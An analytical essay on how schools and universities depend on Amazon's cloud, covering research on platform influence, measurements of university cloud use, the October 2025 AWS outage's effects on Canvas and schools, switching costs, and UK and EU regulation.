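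Control over a school's systems and influence over its teaching can occur separately. A district could move all its servers to AWS and lose some control over its systems without its teachers noticing any difference. A school could also freely choose a platform that then directs its teachers' attention. In Kerssens's account of Dutch classrooms, dashboards show each pupil's progress in real time, compare it with targets and classmates, and encourage teachers to move children "from 'red' to 'green'". In his view, this model treats teaching as performance optimisation. He also says that teachers can always interpret a dashboard in ways that go beyond how it frames a pupil.

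Snappet's use of Amazon's machine learning connects the two levels only loosely. Kerssens attributes the steering to the dashboards' design, and doesn't show that Amazon's services influence which pupils appear in red. His proposed remedy also targets the platforms. Utrecht University and Kennisnet, a Dutch public body for educational technology, began developing a "pedagogical impact assessment" to examine how a platform shapes teaching, alongside the usual privacy checks. If schools can use such an assessment to reject a product, they still have a fair amount of authority over it.

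### How Williamson's view has developed

Williamson was cautious about the wider trend from the start, writing in *Enclouding Education* that it "may be too soon to claim the cloudification of education". He did think the cloud was already enclosing many parts of education. He wanted researchers to analyse what the cloud changes instead of campaigning against it, and said its long-term effects were not yet known.

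By November 2024, Williamson's tone was more urgent, and he discussed Amazon as one of several companies. NEPC's *Critical Keywords of AI in Education* (2024) is the text of a talk he gave in the Netherlands to school leaders, teachers and academics. He argued that adding AI to school software places schools inside the infrastructure of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, "potentially enabling" these companies to influence daily routines while schools lose control. As in 2022, he presented this influence as a possibility. He also returned to habituation, this time in relation to the training that AI companies offer teachers.

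Williamson's most direct example of a company governing was the British firm Faculty AI, not Amazon. England's Department for Education had hired Faculty to run a hackathon and build a prototype for marking pupils' work. The department then gave the firm a £3 million contract for a store of official educational materials, which edtech companies could use to train AI. Faculty suggested that the curriculum would need "codification" so that AI tools could interpret it. Williamson concluded that an AI firm was now "doing the work of government".

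This comes much closer to the fourth step than anything AWS does with a district's files, because a company that restructures the official curriculum may affect what every pupil in the country learns. Yet the department commissioned and paid for the work. It delegated some of its authority and could presumably take it back, whereas the Amazon essay raises the prospect of a company that ministries can no longer control at all.

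Williamson's joint papers from 2024 and 2025 examine ownership and contracts more closely. *Digitalised higher education* (Komljenovic, Birch and colleagues, 2024), whose eighteen authors include Williamson and Kerssens, describes "assetisation" as an emerging mode of governance in universities. Assetisation means turning something, such as a platform or the data it gathers, into property that brings its owner income over time. The paper also states that much remains unknown about digital technology's overall impact on the sector.

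Komljenovic and Williamson (2025), in *The Political Economy of Datafication and Platformization*, list interference with academic governance among the challenges that platforms and AI raise, and call for research on their "concrete effects" in particular settings. They want to know how students and academics experience governance "via contracts and terms of use". This claim is easier to investigate than the one about state-like corporations, because researchers can ask a university for the contract, find out who negotiated it, and check which clauses changed what a lecturer could do.

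## How dependent are schools and universities on Amazon, and can they leave?

AWS reports over 17,000 education customers, but this count is a poor guide to how many institutions depend on it. A primary school that keeps its backups on AWS counts as one customer, and so does Instructure, whose Canvas serves thousands of institutions. A college that uses Canvas but has no AWS account presumably isn't counted. The count also doesn't show how much any customer would lose if AWS stopped working.

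### How many universities use the big clouds

The best independent measurement of universities' use of the big cloud companies is *Heads in the Clouds* (Fiebig, Gürses and colleagues, 2021). Its data end in June 2021, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement since. The paper used an archive, going back to January 2015, of lookups in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Looking up a university's web address usually shows whose machines the site runs on. For universities in seven countries and the *Times Higher Education* top 100, the paper checked whether each had at least one web address that led to Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

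In the United States, 83% of universities had addresses leading to all three companies by June 2021, up from 30% in January 2015. British and Dutch universities more often combined Amazon and Microsoft. Only about half of German universities and about a third of French ones used any of the three. The move to these companies began well before the pandemic, which produced a jump only in video calling.

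The method shows whether a university uses a cloud, but not how much. One forgotten test server counts the same as the whole student records system. The figures for particular services are more informative:

| Country | Universities | Cloud learning management system, 2015 | Same, 2021 | Cloud email, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 260 | 33% | 71% | 78% (2020) |
| United Kingdom | 115 | 13% | 51% | 68% |
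| Netherlands | 19 | 26% | 68% | 53% |
| Switzerland | 14 | 0% | 7% | 21% |
| Austria | 34 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| France | 74 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Germany | 81 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Amazon hosts a large but uncertain share of the learning systems. Fiebig and colleagues found that Canvas and Brightspace ran on Amazon's cloud and Blackboard on Microsoft's, but the On EdTech Newsletter lists Blackboard Learn among the platforms that moved to AWS. Google and Microsoft were the leading email suppliers. They also make the programs that pupils and teachers use every day, such as Google Classroom, Word and Teams, whereas Amazon mostly reaches classrooms through other firms' products.

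Amazon does not dominate the wider cloud market on its own either. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), estimates in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) that AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for rented servers, storage and networking in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google had 5–10%. AWS's share had fallen since 2020, while Microsoft's had grown. These figures cover all customers, not just education.

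### The outage of 20 October 2025

The clearest evidence that schools and universities depend on Amazon comes from an AWS outage. It began at 2:48 a.m. Eastern time in the Northern Virginia region, with a fault in DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and many of Amazon's own services rely on.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one piece of software draws up lists of the addresses to use, and three independent copies of a second program put the latest list into DNS. That night, one copy fell far behind. Another copy put in a newer list and started deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with an outdated one, which the other copy's clean-up deleted. This left DynamoDB with no address, and the automatic system couldn't fix the problem.

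Engineers restored the address by 5:25 a.m., but by then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them, and the backlog overwhelmed it when it tried to reconnect. Servers that were already running mostly kept running, but for hours customers struggled to start new ones. AWS says the event ended at 5:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after it began.

Canvas took even longer to recover. At the University of Central Florida, it was down from 3:11 a.m. to 7:17 p.m., according to the university's service notice (Hicks, 2025), which also advised staff to move assignment and quiz deadlines. A Canvas outage in 2017 lasted only about three and a half hours.

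The Express (2025), a student newspaper at Las Positas College in California, reported that about 7,000 institutions lost access to Canvas. That may be too high, because Instructure's notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Canvas Instructure* (2025), mentions only customers in one of its regions. EdScoop reports that Canvas has 30 million users, but for the same reason they can't all have lost access. Colleges as far from Virginia as the west coast did lose it, though.

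An AWS outage cut schools off from a wide range of systems. Langreo (2025), in *AWS Outage Hit Schools Hard*, describes a Michigan high school where pupils were due to take the PSAT, a national test, the next day. They couldn't check their accounts because the College Board's website was down. The district also lost access to Clever, which it uses for student information, the web filter Securly and the assessment tool Formative. At a junior high school in Illinois, pupils couldn't log in to any of their learning apps because ClassLink, the single sign-on service, had failed. The school's visitor screening system, Raptor, was also down, so only people who had visited before could come in.

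Some systems kept working. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Canvas and the lecture recording service Panopto failed at the university while the marking tool Gradescope stayed up. Las Positas could still use its student portal and its class registration site. Teachers in Illinois used books and workbooks instead, and the PSAT in Michigan went ahead as planned.

Many of these schools and colleges depended on AWS through a company they had hired for something else. Western Washington University explained in *RESOLVED* (2025), a running notice about the outage, that Canvas couldn't return until Amazon restored the services Instructure uses. Schools would find it hard to avoid this dependence by checking every supplier, because US districts used an average of 2,982 edtech tools in 2024–25, according to an Instructure report that Langreo cites.

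This is good evidence for Williamson and his co-authors' argument about dependence, but not for control. Nobody at Amazon decided that pupils should work on paper that Monday, and a power cut would have stopped the same lessons.

A supplier gains control over a university when it can get its way by threatening to withdraw its service. Fiebig and colleagues point out that Zoom prevented academics at New York University from holding an online event in 2020, and that the software site GitHub restricted users in Iran, Cuba and other places to comply with US sanctions. They worry that a learning system's supplier could similarly shut out students of certain nationalities, and so in effect decide whom a university can teach. The Zoom case shows that the risk is real for services people use directly. Fiebig and colleagues give no example of AWS doing this to a university, and base their argument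 on what cloud companies could do.

### What makes it hard to leave

A supplier's threats are less effective if its customers can easily switch, but the CMA found that less than 1% of cloud customers switch each year. Some probably stay because they are satisfied, since customers praised the cloud's quality and innovation. The CMA also concluded that commercial and technical barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider.

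The barrier that has received most attention is the egress fee, which a cloud company charges for sending data out. Suppose a university in the United States moves 200 terabytes of lecture recordings and research data from AWS to a competitor over the internet in one month. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, lists the lower tiers of AWS's prices for most US regions, and DigitalOcean's *Understanding AWS's Egress Costs* gives the rate above 150 terabytes. With 1,000 gigabytes to the terabyte, the bill is:

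| Data | Price per gigabyte | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.1 TB | Free | $0 |
| Next 9.9 TB | $0.09 | $891 |
| Next 40 TB | $0.085 | $3,400 |
| Next 100 TB | $0.07 | $7,000 |
| Last 50 TB | $0.05 | $2,500 |
| **Total** | | **$13,791** |

The university may not have to pay this. Since October 2025, AWS has made clear that customers anywhere can request credits for transfers between clouds while they switch, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Customers in Britain now have a contractual right to free transfer for 180 days, even if they are moving only one service. In 2016, AWS also announced a discount for researchers that waived egress fees up to 15% of an institution's monthly bill. That would help a little with a one-off move, but would be more useful to a laboratory that regularly shares large files.

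Even at full price, the $13,791 fee is what an engineer on $100,000 a year earns in about seven weeks. Five such engineers working on the move for six months would earn $250,000, about eighteen times the fee. Customers seem to take a similar view. DIGIT, reporting on the CMA's research, says egress fees weren't at the front of their minds. They found switching more complicated than they had expected, and it took IT staff away from their main work. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* cautions that the fees may have influenced even customers who don't name them as decisive. Still, *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) seems right that abolishing the fees will do little by itself.

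The larger technical problem is software that works only with Amazon's services. A lecture recording is the same file on any cloud, but a program that uses Amazon's DynamoDB database sends it commands in the company's own format, and someone has to rewrite those parts before the program can use another company's database. AWS has more than 200 services and now publishes a register of the formats in which customers can export their data from them. This helps customers move their data, but they still have to rewrite the code. AI is likely to make that work cheaper. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the effort of switching "at least to a degree", and both AWS and Microsoft now offer AI tools that help with a move.

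Staff skills are another obstacle, because someone who has spent years running systems on AWS has to relearn part of the job on Microsoft's cloud. If the free training that Williamson and his co-authors call habituating helps Amazon keep customers, it probably does so by teaching skills that only partly transfer to other clouds.

Contracts appear to be a smaller obstacle to leaving. Many large customers promise to spend a certain amount with one company, usually in return for a discount, and a university partway through such an agreement may have to wait for it to end. But the CMA found that competitors can profitably bid against these agreements, and concluded that the agreements don't harm competition in their present form.

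A school that uses AWS only through Canvas has no Amazon contract to end and no free data transfer to claim. To get off AWS, it would have to replace Canvas, which would involve retraining and copying courses, or persuade Instructure to move. Instructure told AWS that it stays for "the proven reliability, scalability, security" of the service.

### What regulators had done by December 2026

British and European regulators have focused on switching between cloud providers. In July 2025, the CMA's investigators recommended that its board prioritise investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. That status lets the CMA impose binding rules on a company's conduct. In March 2026, the board instead accepted voluntary commitments from both companies. Kip Meek, who had chaired the original investigation, told The Stack that this was "perfectly sensible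 and pragmatic".

Six months later both companies had dropped fees for customers who switch and had begun connecting their data centres directly to competitors', starting with Google's, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between suppliers. It asked developers for technical evidence on these points by 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). The CMA plans another progress report in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a full cloud investigation.

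Amazon is under pressure in Britain, but no binding CMA order covers its cloud. Microsoft faces a tougher process over its business software, including Windows and Office, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling. That ruling may matter more to most schools than anything the CMA does about AWS, because they use Microsoft's programs directly.

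The European Union has gone further with its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and prohibits cloud companies from obstructing customers who want to switch. Until 12 January 2027, the companies can still charge departing customers what the transfer costs them, but after that date they can charge nothing. They can go on recovering their costs from customers who use two clouds side by side.

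All these measures help organisations that buy cloud services directly. They may also help schools indirectly, by letting edtech firms bargain harder or spread their products across two cloud providers, but a school can't make its supplier do either.

### Bargaining together and running their own systems

The legal scholar Michael Veale argues that individual schools bargain badly with large technology companies and would do better to act collectively. Fiebig and colleagues similarly argue that most universities lack the economic or political power to press their own values on suppliers unless they coordinate.

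A dispute in Denmark tested whether schools could stop using a large technology company's software, though the company was Google rather than Amazon. In July 2022 the Danish Data Protection Agency banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's education software in its schools. The agency suspended the ban that September to give the municipality time to fix the problems. In January 2024 the agency ordered 53 municipalities to stop passing pupils' data to Google for purposes such as developing Google's own products. The municipalities then obtained new terms, and their schools kept using the software.

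Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the justice ministry told parliament that negotiation had resolved its privacy concerns about Microsoft's cloud products. Fiebig and colleagues report that Eindhoven University of Technology then cited the ministry's letter as a reason to move its email to Microsoft. In both countries public bodies changed a technology company's terms, which counts against the idea that such companies have escaped their control. But the better terms also removed a reason to leave.

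Germany shows that alternatives can work on a large scale for institutions that want to be less dependent. About 77% of its universities had web addresses that pointed to Moodle or Stud.IP, two open-source learning systems that universities can run on their own machines, and two-thirds had addresses for BigBlueButton, an open-source video tool. Fiebig and colleagues attribute this partly to a strong tradition of academic self-government and a national research network through which IT staff share knowledge. They recommend that universities elsewhere invest in open-source tools, rebuild their IT departments and pool the work, so that smaller institutions can use what larger ones develop.

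This plan is plausible for a large university but much less so for a primary school, which would need a local authority or national body to run the servers for it. The school would then depend on that body, but could at least hold it to account through public channels.

### The case for staying

Many institutions have good reasons to stay with AWS or products that run on it. One is cost, which the Department for Education expects to be steadier and often lower than with local servers. Running a system in-house also doesn't automatically make it more private, as Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge. In-house hosting lets the university inspect and fix the software, but this is of little use without staff who have the time to do so.

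Security is a strong reason to use AWS, particularly for small institutions. AWS can spread the cost of specialist engineers across all its customers, while a school may have one technician who also looks after the printers. But a fault or a successful attack at a large supplier can affect thousands of institutions at once.

The October outage looks worse than it was. If Canvas was down for sixteen hours and had no other failures that year, it was available 99.8% of the time. A school server that breaks on a Thursday night and waits until Monday for a spare part is down for longer, but it doesn't make the national news. The main difference is that a cloud failure affects everyone at once, so a college can't borrow its neighbour's system, and a fault during exams could disrupt much of a country.

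Edtech firms could reduce this risk by keeping a working copy of their systems in a second region. During the outage, customers who had copied their DynamoDB tables to other regions could still reach those copies, though the data lagged behind. Using a second cloud company would give more protection but would cost more and require more skills. Schools have cheaper options. Langreo reports that the San Antonio district in Texas requires teachers to keep five days of paper lesson plans and trains principals to take attendance and send children home without technology. These plans would also work after a cyberattack or if the district's own servers failed.
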